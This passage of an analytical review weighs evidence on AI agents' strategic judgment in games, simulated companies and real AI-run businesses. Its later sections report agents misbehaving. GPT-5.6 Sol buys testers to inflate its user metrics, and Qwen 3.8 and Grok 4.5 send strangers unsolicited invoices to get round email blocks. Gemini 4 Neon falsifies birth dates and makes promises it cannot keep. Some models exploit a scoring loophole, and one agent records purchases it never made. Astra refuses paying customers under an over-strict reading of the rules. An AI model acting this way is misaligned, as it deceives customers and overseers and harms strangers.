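The ranking of planners can also depend on the executor. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) had three models plan for themselves and for each other on 158 web tasks that no model had completed without a separate planner. When the plans were lists of subgoals, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the three planners for GPT-4.1-mini but the worst for itself. These differences were only three and eight tasks, so the exact order may not replicate. Still, the possibility is a reason not to generalise from one executor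 to all of them.

The form of a plan may matter too. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) concludes that separating planner from executor isn't enough if the same generic executor carries out every kind of plan. For example, a planner might recommend trying three suppliers and keeping the best. An executor that always works through a list once, in order, may order from all three.

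### Urgent events and early investment

An experiment can change how planning is organised while keeping the model and the executors fixed. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six planning systems in a free game similar to Civilization. All six used the same language model and the same six controllers, which handled such things as research, cities and armies. Each system played ten games of 150 turns.

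Jin and colleagues argue that a model planning everything in a single response reacts too strongly to urgent events. When an enemy army approaches, the model plans more soldiers and neglects granaries and marketplaces, which slowly strengthen the whole civilization. Their system, SAGA, therefore writes a separate plan for each area, so an attack can change the military plan without replacing the plan for the cities.

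SAGA finished with an average of 16.3 buildings, while none of the other systems averaged more than 7.5. This was its only statistically significant lead over all five rivals. SAGA also had the highest average final score, at 60.7. The two strongest rivals scored 47.8 and 43.7, and SAGA's leads over them could have been due to chance ($p = 0.06$ and $0.10$). Jin and colleagues had to adapt most of the rival systems from other games, which may have put those systems at a disadvantage.

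The building results fit the argument about urgency, but the military results complicate it. SAGA also finished with the strongest army, at 59.3 points of attack strength, compared with 7.8 to 35.9 for the other systems. If the other systems had neglected buildings to raise soldiers, we might expect them to have had more soldiers. The measure counts only surviving units, so they may have raised many soldiers and lost them, or they may have had weaker economies. Counting everything each system built during the game would help decide between these explanations.

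It's also unclear how much the separate plans contributed, because Jin and colleagues removed other parts of SAGA one at a time but never the division into areas. Without the tools for looking up details, SAGA averaged 3.8 buildings. Without the regular reviews, which set goals and check progress every six turns, it averaged 5.9 and completed fewer than half as many technologies, although its army remained strong. Both versions still had separate plans but built less than the best rival, so separate plans alone were not enough to protect early investment. The reviews seem to have mattered a lot, probably because they prompted the planner to finish what it had started.

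SAGA's design may have mattered more than the choice of model. With GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, SAGA averaged 51.2 over five games, slightly above the best rival with the stronger model. Jin and colleagues also wrote expert advice into the prompts, so part of the strategy came from people. A high score for SAGA is therefore good evidence about the planning system as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the judgment of the language model inside it.

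Good advice can also fail to change what a system does. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play five games in a row on a map with few resources, writing a review after each game for use in the next. SAGA's score rose from 31 to 61 by the third game and then fell back to 35. The reviews correctly identified that it was building too many soldiers and neglecting research, but it kept doing both. A single overall score would not distinguish this from a failure to identify the problem.

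### Knowing what one can carry out

If one planner consistently does better than another with the same executor, and their harnesses are equally good, it is probably better at directing that executor. This is useful evidence of strategic judgment that final scores from complete players can't provide. A tie is harder to interpret, for the same reasons as in the Risk tournament.

But separating planning from execution removes part of what a strategist normally has to judge, namely which plans suit its own abilities. For example, an evaluator who gave AlphaStar's Stalker strategy to an ordinary executor would have concluded that AlphaStar's judgment was poor, even though AlphaStar could execute the strategy well.

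Conversely, a system that both plans and executes may fail because it keeps choosing plans that are too difficult for it. If a more capable system executes those plans, they may succeed and make the planner look wise. Similarly, if Frederick the Great's rivals had been given a much better army, their results would no longer be evidence of whether they shared his sense of how much to attempt.

Planners can learn something about an unfamiliar executor during a test. In CivBench V, models often changed their priorities a little and watched what the game's AI did before changing them further. An evaluator could let each planner practise with the executor first. The evaluator could also ask the planner, before each major order, how likely the executor is to carry it out, and compare the answers with what happens. If a manager expects a clerk to sell 500 DVD players in a week and the clerk sells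 fewer, the manager may have chosen the wrong product or misjudged the clerk, and an evaluator can't tell which from the sales figures alone.

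## Simulated companies

Evaluators run simulations in which one agent receives some money and a business, makes every decision for a simulated year or more, and gets a score at the end, usually its bank balance. Designers offer these simulations as tests of strategy because the agent has to infer what customers want from what they do, spend money weeks before any comes back, and deal with a market that may change after it has settled on a plan. Because only the final result is scored, the agent also has to decide what matters along the way.

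But the final sum also depends on both planning and execution, which the experiments with shared executors tried to separate. The simulations differ in how much strategic judgment they require, and how well simple rules perform in each one helps show how much it requires.

### Vending-Bench 2

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with \$500, finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. The machine costs \$2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait and switch, deliveries can arrive late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business.

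In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of \$15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with \$11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with \$10,937. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, noticed that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices. Steady tool use is a matter of execution, and getting low prices is mostly a tactical skill, as it was for the shop agent.

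Two groups that built rival simulations have criticised the vending business. He, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *YC-Bench*, object that the business gives feedback too quickly. An agent that sets a bad price sees sales drop the next day, so it can find a good price by trial and error. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, point out that a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. For example, an agent might get a discount by promising to order a thousand cases next month. Its profit would then partly measure how well it can persuade another language model.

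The complaint about feedback seems right for prices, but less so for supply. An agent that relies on one supplier may do well for months before that supplier closes, so finding a second one in advance takes some foresight.

### Clients that can't be trusted

YC-Bench, released in April 2026, delays some of the feedback. The agent runs a startup for a year with \$200,000 and eight employees, choosing contracts from a market and assigning staff to them. About a third of the clients are bad. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. Missing the deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment. Bad clients offer competitive pay, so the agent can recognise them only from its own record of failures.

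Each completed contract builds trust with that client, which can eventually halve the work on later contracts and gives access to better ones, but it slightly reduces trust with every other client. A sound strategy is therefore to pick one or two reliable clients early and stay with them. Wages rise with every completed contract, so an agent that spreads its work across many clients gets steadily less value from what it pays its staff.

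He et al. tested 12 models, each with three seeds (numbers that fix the random features of a simulation). Only three models averaged about \$1 million or more: Claude Opus 4.6 (\$1.27 million), GLM-5 (\$1.21 million) and GPT-5.4 (\$1.00 million). Kimi-K2.5 came fourth with \$409,000, and about half the models lost money. After roughly 60 days, the best models had concentrated on one or two clients and pulled ahead.

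The researchers also ran a greedy baseline, which always accepts the highest-paying contract available and assigns the whole staff to it. According to the online leaderboard that He and colleagues maintain, it went bankrupt in all three runs. So taking the best immediate gain doesn't work in this simulation, and the successful models must have done something more. But the baseline doesn't use past results. A rule that also dropped any client after two failures would be only slightly more complicated, and testing it would show how much of the models' success came from learning to avoid such clients.

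Many models never learned to avoid bad clients. These clients offered 32% of the contracts, and for half the models they made up an even larger share of the contracts accepted. He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to a failure to spot them. That is only a handful of cases, since the paper lists 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs and the leaderboard lists ten. Every agent's prompt also included a warning that some clients were unreliable and instructions on where to look for patterns of failure, so the agents only had to find out which clients to avoid.

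Note-keeping was the best predictor of success. An agent sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a scratchpad. The top three models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, and most of the others wrote fewer than one. A stronger model may both write more notes and choose better contracts, so this doesn't show that notes caused the success. To test whether they did, an evaluator could give every agent a correct list of the bad clients. If a weak model then did well, it had been failing to learn or remember which clients were bad, but if it kept accepting their contracts, it was failing to use that information.

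Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have had the second problem. It wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one of them, it wrote a note to do one task at a time, accepted four on the next turn, and averaged about seven at once over the run. He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution. However, their prompt included an instruction to run several tasks at once when possible, so Sonnet may have followed that instruction instead of its own better rule.

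The amount of memory also mattered. When He and colleagues let four models see 30 turns instead of 20, three earned more, including GPT-5.4 Mini, whose final balance rose by 123%, but GPT-5.4 earned less. With more than 30 turns, every model did worse than at its best setting.

An agent needs some strategic judgment to identify reliable clients from late and indirect evidence and then commit to them. But reliable clients stay reliable all year, so once the agent has found them, it never needs to reconsider its choice.

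### CEO-Bench

CEO-Bench has a market that keeps changing. The agent runs NovaMind, a software subscription company, for 500 days. It starts with \$1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has left at the end. If the balance drops below zero, the run ends. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes an unrelated suite that tests financial and operational work inside a fictional company.

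The agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and customer support, and negotiates with large clients. The simulated customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets and standards, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research.

Each customer requires a certain quality $Q^{\text{req}}$ at a given price and leaves if no plan offers it. However, customers reconsider only when their next bill is due, so a mistake may take weeks to cost the company a customer. Satisfaction also changes slowly:

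$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,(Q_t - Q_t^{\text{req}})$$

Here $S_t$ is satisfaction on day $t$, $Q_t$ is the quality the customer experiences, and $\lambda$ sets how long past experience counts. Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda = 0.9$ and quality suddenly falls 10 points short of what a previously neutral customer requires. Satisfaction is down 1 point after the first day, 5.2 after a week and 9.6 after a month. The agent can't see these numbers, only the complaints, cancellations and drop in new customers, and it has to work out which of its decisions caused them.

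A competitor periodically raises the quality that customers expect. It quickly copies improvements to the whole product, and can remove 20% to 50% of the agent's accumulated lead at once. Improvements for a single customer group are harder to copy, so the agent has to choose between a better product for everybody and a lasting advantage with a few groups.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models in the July 2026 version, running each three times. These are some of the results:

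| Player | Cash after best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | \$15.8 million | not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | \$12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | \$11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | \$2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | \$0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | \$0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | \$0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | nothing | 3 of 3 |

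Only three models finished any run with more than \$1 million. Most of the others might have done better by leaving the money in the bank, depending on an idle company's fixed costs.

The three successful models used different strategies. Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers until the final week and continued to revise its plans. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early but had none left by the middle of the run, and GPT-5.6 Sol gradually reduced its customers to zero by day 420. Letting customers go can make sense when only the cash held on day 500 counts. A real company's owner would probably object, because a software company without customers is worth little more than its cash.

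Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 also ranked in opposite order on two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite an average of about \$5,700 for Fable 5 on Vending-Bench 2, roughly half of what Opus 4.7 earned. On CEO-Bench, Fable 5's best run finished with more than a hundred times as much as Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to wait and protect its cash, which may suit a vending machine better than a company that has to invest before it can grow. The reversal is evidence against treating "running a simulated company" as a single skill, but it doesn't prove that the two tests measure different abilities, because the harness and scoring method also differed.

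### How much three runs can show

Chen and colleagues rank the models by their best run, which favours models that take large risks. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average over all three was about \$3.8 million, compared with \$11.3 million for its best run. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt but never made a profit. A model that survives one run in three could have a true survival rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the order of the leading models is very uncertain.

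All the runs also used the same seed, so repeating them shows how much a model's behaviour varies, but not how well it would cope with a different pattern of economic shocks.

The fixed rule keeps its prices constant, spends \$6,000 a day improving the product for one customer group and \$750 a day advertising to that group, and buys enough computing capacity for recent use. It had advantages that the agents lacked. Chen and colleagues chose it from 24 settings after running all of them on the same seed they used for the models. The rule also takes the best advertising channel for its customers from the simulator's table, while the agents have to discover it.

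Picking the best of many runs raises a score even when no player is better than another. If results were normally distributed, the best of 24 equally good players would finish about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of three about 0.8. The 24 settings weren't equally good, but one seed isn't enough to tell how much of the rule's \$15.8 million came from a sound policy and how much from a good fit with that particular run.

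### What the better models did differently

Chen and colleagues also compared some of the models' behaviour on three measures.

- **Finding hidden information.** They calculated how much of each model's advertising money went to the best channel for the customers it wanted. Choosing at random would put 20% there. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse.
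- **Forecasting.** Every week, the agent predicted its cash balance four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors than the other three.
- **Planning for contingencies.** They counted how often a model used the word "if" in its notes. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used it more.

The advertising measure is the most convincing, because it compares an agent's choices with a correct answer the agent could have worked out from its data. Forecasting is useful too, though an agent that barely spends can predict its cash more easily than one that spends wildly. Counting "if" is much weaker, because it partly measures writing style, and both models that scored well come from Anthropic.

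The choice of models also exaggerates the pattern. Chen and colleagues compared two of the best models with three of the worst, and almost anything that good models do more often would separate those groups. The comparison left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the second-best run. If Sol had scored badly on all three measures, they would look much less like the causes of success.

A fourth comparison, of development spending, bears more directly on the choice of direction. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on particular customer groups, where the competitor copies more slowly, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. Under the fixed rule, the share was about 97% while it was investing. The researchers wrote that policy into the rule, whereas Fable 5 had to discover it during the run.

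### Different results in June and July

Press reports in June gave very different figures. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* lists Fable 5 first with \$47.2 million, followed by Opus 4.8 with \$27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with \$21.3 million. By July, Opus 4.8's best result had fallen by more than 90%, and GPT-5.5's had dropped to \$33,000. The fixed rule had \$15.8 million both times, so it moved from fourth place to first.

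The June and July results differ partly in which models ran and how. The June results covered 14 models and came out before Chen and colleagues added GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that one of Fable 5's June runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some requests in the other two. Fable 5's June score was therefore partly the result of Opus 4.8's work. The July table lists three runs for Fable 5, two of which lasted the full 500 days.

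None of this explains why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 earned so much less. Runs by the same model vary enormously, so luck could account for some of the difference, but probably not for two such large falls at once. More likely, the simulator changed. A possible sign of this is that the July paper's main text and appendix differ on what happens when a usage limit is too low. The main text applies a fixed penalty to quality, while the appendix scales down the customer's whole experience and explicitly contrasts this with a fixed penalty.

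The difference could be worth a lot of money. Suppose a product has a quality of 50 and customers can use it only half as much as they want. A fixed penalty of 5 would lower the quality to 45, while scaling would lower it to 25. Under the fixed penalty, an agent could sell subscriptions, deliver very little and save on computing, but under scaling its customers would leave. Computing is by far the largest cost in Chen and colleagues' estimate of what the company could earn.

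If Chen and colleagues changed this between versions, it would also explain why the fixed rule's result stayed the same, provided its usage limits were generous enough to satisfy its customers. This is an inference from the two descriptions, and the researchers may have just kept the old figure for the rule. If the inference is right, some of the June scores came from finding a loophole, which takes some ingenuity but is poor evidence that an agent could run a software company.

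### Shorter runs, weaker competitors and other harnesses

Chen and colleagues also changed parts of the simulation to find out what made it hard. In one test they cut the run from 500 days to 50 and told the agents so. Every model they tested still lost money. Something besides length must contribute to the difficulty, since otherwise a run a tenth as long should have been much easier.

The models may be bad at coordinating even a short plan, as Chen and colleagues conclude. But 50 days is very little time for an investment to pay off. In its best 500-day run, Fable 5 had only about \$626,000 left on day 30 and made its money later. An agent that knows it has 50 days should invest less, and these agents apparently didn't cut back enough. A profit was possible at least in the earlier version, where GPT-5.5 made one, according to The Decoder. Running the fixed rule for 50 days would give a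 useful comparison.

In another test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 run the company against weaker competitors or none. Weaker competitors generally made the task easier, and removing the competitor made it much easier. They take this as evidence that a changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty. However, the competitor raises customers' expectations over time, and high expectations would be expensive to meet even if they never changed. An evaluator could separate the effect of change from the effect of high expectations by setting expectations at their final level from the first day. Sonnet 4.6 doing well under those conditions would show that its trouble had been with change, while doing badly would show that the market was too demanding for it even without change.

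The harness also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues used a simple one that clears the agent's history every simulated week and keeps only a file of notes. When they moved Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, two popular programming harnesses, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. The June version found the same with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused this.

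### CEO Arena

In CEO-Bench the competitor follows a formula. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO ARENA*, instead put eight companies in one market for 500 days, each run by a different model. Every company starts with \$500,000 and makes decisions about such things as prices, stock, advertising and research once a week. Customers choose between the companies' offers or buy nothing. In simplified form, the chance that a customer picks company $i$ is

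$$P_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{v_0} + \sum_k e^{v_k}}$$

where $v_i$ measures how attractive the company's offer is and $v_0$ how attractive it is to buy nothing. Suppose there are only two companies and all three options are equally attractive, so that each gets a third of the customers. If one company doubles its $e^{v}$, its share rises to a half and its rival's falls to a quarter. Half of its new customers came from the rival, and the other half would otherwise have bought nothing.

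A company's own accounts don't show which kind of customer it gained. Yan and colleagues find out with a method they call *matched replacement*. They run the market with all eight models, then run it again with the same seed and a fixed rule in place of one model. The other seven models keep their companies and can react to the newcomer. The difference in the replaced company's result is that model's private gain over the rule, and the differences at the other seven companies are its effect on rivals:

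$$\text{effect on the market} = \text{private gain} + \text{total effect on rivals}$$

Nobody could do this with a real business, because the same year happens only once.

Yan and colleagues replaced each model in turn and used three seeds, which made 27 markets in all. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it started with. The table gives averages in thousands of dollars:

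| Player | Score | Private gain over the rule | Effect on rivals | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 116 | 350 | 467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 23 | 134 | 157 |
| Fixed rule | −47 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | 109 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
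| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned \$132,000 more than the rule did in its place, but its rivals together earned \$221,000 less, so the market as a whole was worse off. GPT-6 Astra did better than the rule in every seed, and so did the market as a whole. The eight companies together still lost money in those markets, but less than they did with the rule in Astra's place.

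Yan and colleagues looked for explanations in the traces and present what they found as hypotheses. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity and took more orders, and its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting back. Astra repeatedly trimmed unused stock and capacity, and its rivals saved more than they lost in revenue. Three seeds are few for effects this variable, and Sol's effect on the market was negative in only two of them. Only four of the 56 effects of one model on another met the researchers' criterion for stability.

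Replacing a model with the rule in the same company can also give a different ranking from their average scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash has a lower average score than the rule, but it earned slightly more than the rule did in its place. This direct comparison is fairer because both face the same seed and the same seven rivals, but it uses only three pairs of runs, while each average score uses 24.

Matched replacement doesn't separate planning from execution, because it swaps the whole agent. If a model drafts a good plan but fails to submit it before the week's deadline, the company continues with its old policy and the score suffers. Sol's success could come from a sound strategy or from accurate stock-keeping. The method does reveal an agent's effect on other companies, which every other score in these simulations leaves out. An evaluator who saw only Sol's profit wouldn't know that it came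 with larger losses for other companies, and those losses matter if the test is meant to find out whether an agent is dangerous.

### When a fixed rule beats a model

The rule that beat every model in CEO-Bench has no strategic judgment. It would keep spending \$6,000 a day on the same customers long after they had lost interest, as long as it had the cash. The judgment came from the researchers, who decided which information the rule would use, and from a search that tried 24 versions on the same simulated period and kept the best one.

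Fable 5 had to find its direction during the run, so its \$12.6 million may reflect better judgment than the rule's \$15.8 million, and losing to the rule isn't evidence that it lacks judgment. An evaluator could make the contest fairer by trying the rule on new seeds or giving the agents 24 practice years. CEO Arena is closer to a fair contest because Yan and colleagues chose their rule in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds. That rule still scored higher on average than five of the eight models. This is better evidence that those models either chose badly or carried out their plans badly, but the scores don't distinguish between the two.

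The CEO-Bench rule shows that a simple, steady policy can make good money in that market. Most models lost most of their million, and an impossible market can't be the reason, though the rule did have its head start on advertising. The result also weakens the benchmark's claim to test adaptation, because Chen and colleagues built a market that keeps changing, yet a rule that never changed its prices or its customers did better than any model. A future model might beat the rule by finding a good group of customers in the first month and never reconsidering that choice.

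Agents that do adapt may earn much more. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with up to about \$2.2 billion, and the rule earned less than 1% of that. But they describe the estimate as rough, and no player has come close to it.

An evaluator could test adaptation more directly by making the customers that the rule targets stop buying halfway through the run. The rule would keep targeting them. A model that responded by finding new customers would show strategic judgment, even if it finished with less money than the rule made in the original market.

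## Real businesses run by AI agents

The designer of a simulated company decides how its customers behave, so there is usually some way to make money and the agent only has to find it. In a real market, that isn't guaranteed. The agent may choose a product nobody wants, or customers may never hear of it, and even the people running the test don't know whether the money and time they provide are enough for any business to succeed. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where a machine was already in place. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing when it had to think of businesses and find real customers.

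### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

That result comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, a contest in which models invent their own businesses and try to make the most profit. Three models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with \$1,000 per business. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules barred it from contacting strangers uninvited and required it to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

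All 15 businesses lost money. In this table, spending is revenue plus losses:

| Model | Businesses with a sale | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 5 | 0 | \$0 | \$447 | \$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 of 5 | 11 | \$698 | \$1,711 | \$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 of 5 | 1 | \$128 | \$1,410 | \$256 |

These figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

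Fable's businesses show how much the choice of product mattered. It earned \$338 from two orders for same-day funeral programmes and \$316 from four energy-code reports for builders. Its other five sales, from a Santa-themed business and a translation service, brought in about \$44 in total, while those two businesses spent about \$325. At roughly \$9 a sale, even well-run advertising would have been unlikely to cover its cost.

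The models also differed in what they were willing to do. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help although the agents were supposed to work without any.

### Restraint or inactivity

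An agent that left its \$1,000 in the bank would have beaten every entrant, so the ranking partly measures restraint in spending. Astra came first after spending about a quarter as much as Fable. According to Faisal, Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." With five businesses each, even Astra's lead over Fable could be luck ($p \approx 0.10$ on a rank-based test).

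The calculation may well have been right. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 1.7%, eleven sales would take about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales, worth about \$1,650 at Fable's average price, and Fable would still have lost a little money.

But an agent can reach a correct conclusion for poor reasons. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs attributed Astra's conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra's advertising budget supports this view.

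Astra spent about \$65 per business on ads. Fable's spending averaged about \$2.60 a click, and at that price Astra would have bought 25 clicks for each business. A business with a healthy 4% conversion rate would still get no sale from 25 clicks 36% of the time ($0.96^{25} \approx 0.36$). Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 74 clicks. Astra may have paid less per click, but it probably learned little about whether any one of its ideas could work.

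Astra also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Caution about spending can't explain these refusals. A belief in doing nothing could explain the \$254 loss at Gathered Portrait, one of its businesses, only if Astra reached that belief late.

The trace could help distinguish judgment from inactivity if it records what Astra expected and when. Suppose Astra estimated the price of a click and the share of visitors who would buy, chose a stopping point, and stopped there. Its small losses would then be the cost of a sensible test. If Astra had just predicted failure and waited for a human to reply, the same losses would be weak evidence about its judgment. Running the same agent for three months would also help, because an agent with good judgment should invest more when it has time to earn the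 money back.

The score also doesn't count what a business learned or built. Fable's energy-code service spent \$450 to earn \$316 in its first three days, and a real owner might reasonably want to continue it. It still ranks below Astra's Exhibit Volume, which lost \$18 and had no customers.

### Invoices to strangers and long sleeps

Bottleneck Labs, a small firm that publishes its results on its own blog, ran two trials in 2026 with much looser rules. In the first, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours, \$350 and an existing iPhone app, and was told to grow the business as much as possible, "now". The number of users rose from 61 to 66, the money fell to \$250.50, and no new revenue came in.

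GPT-5.6 Sol started sensibly by reviewing the app's cash, users and subscriptions and deciding that finding customers mattered more than improving the code. But bot detection kept it from posting on websites, and login errors kept it from advertising. It then paid \$99.50 for 50 testers to raise the user count, and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app. This is the kind of tampering with measurements that Christiano worried about, and it took no long-range planning. In the last 12 hours, the model changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

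The second trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models \$300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers and together spent about \$360 of their money. Running the models cost around \$2,800.

Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of people's public code. After email providers blocked its messages, it turned to the payment company Stripe, which emails customers when they receive an invoice. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling \$12,350, for reviews they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5, which had been emailing job seekers about a résumé service, did the same, with invoices totalling another \$81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices.

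Qwen cleverly solved its immediate problem, the email limit, by sending invoices. But its skill at delivering messages only let it pursue a bad plan further. The recipients had no reason to pay, and their complaints ended the run.

Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Waiting saves computing costs and can be sensible after sending offers, but it is harder to defend when nobody has seen the product. All seven businesses together had only 11 genuine visitors. Even a good website would probably make no sale to 11 people, so the lack of revenue is better evidence of the agents' failure to reach customers than of the quality of what they were selling. Bottleneck Labs published the traces, which should show whether Muse was waiting for anything in particular.

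### The limits of a three-day trial

A strategy that depends on reputation or repeat customers needs more than three days to work, so an agent that spent the time earning good reviews would look worse than one that spent nothing. Real founders also often start with contacts and some knowledge of a trade, while these agents opened new accounts and had to persuade strangers. Some obstacles had nothing to do with judgment. A person would have passed most of the bot checks that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, and Bottleneck Labs admits that part of the payment system it supplied was broken.

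The samples are also tiny. MMM-Bench had five businesses per model, all in the weeks before Christmas, and Bottleneck Labs ran each model once in its second trial. Neither organisation gave people the same money, rules and deadline as the agents. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the agents performed badly or had an almost impossible task. The 4% conversion rate is no substitute, because it presumably includes businesses that had years to improve their websites.

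### How Project Vend became profitable

Project Vend has run for much longer. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock and set the prices, and the shop lost money. When someone offered \$100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which cost \$15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and charged \$3 for a cola that staff could get free from a neighboring fridge.

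Most of these were tactical mistakes, because the goal was clear and the feedback was quick. The agent's handling of discounts was more like a failure to stick to a plan. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent said it would eliminate discount codes, then brought them back within days.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. An improved harness also gave the agent a customer-tracking system, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

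Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to check both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

A second agent, installed as chief executive to set targets and control discounts, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money despite the chief executive.

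The improvement seems to have come largely from better execution and a better harness. Nobody can say how much the newer models contributed, because Anthropic changed the harness during the same period. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made it much easier to sell metal cubes at a profit. Running the shop also required few decisions about direction, since its customers worked in the building and told the agent what they wanted.

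Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in company offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, doubts that humans could now do much better at running the original machine. He has an obvious interest in the answer, and his view is only an impression because there was no human-run machine for comparison. He also said that agents do better in simpler businesses and struggle with many requests at once. In a trial with about 25 journalists, an agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then hurriedly ordered everything the night before the deadline.

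### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since tried businesses that have to attract the public. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received \$100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

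Luna's choice of stock was much less impressive. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes the shop in April, with two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Five months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news site's report that the shop had no customers, had nothing useful for sale and was losing money fast.

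This is the closest real case to the agent with the storeroom full of DVD players. Luna could do each of the tasks involved in opening a shop, but it apparently didn't find a range of goods that people wanted, and months of poor sales should have prompted it to try something else. Many new shops run by people also lose money at first, though, and an evaluator would need to read the traces to tell whether Luna kept its approach or tried several that failed.

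Luna also had trouble remembering its own decisions. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a staff policy it had written. A better harness might fix this memory failure without improving Luna's judgment about what to sell.

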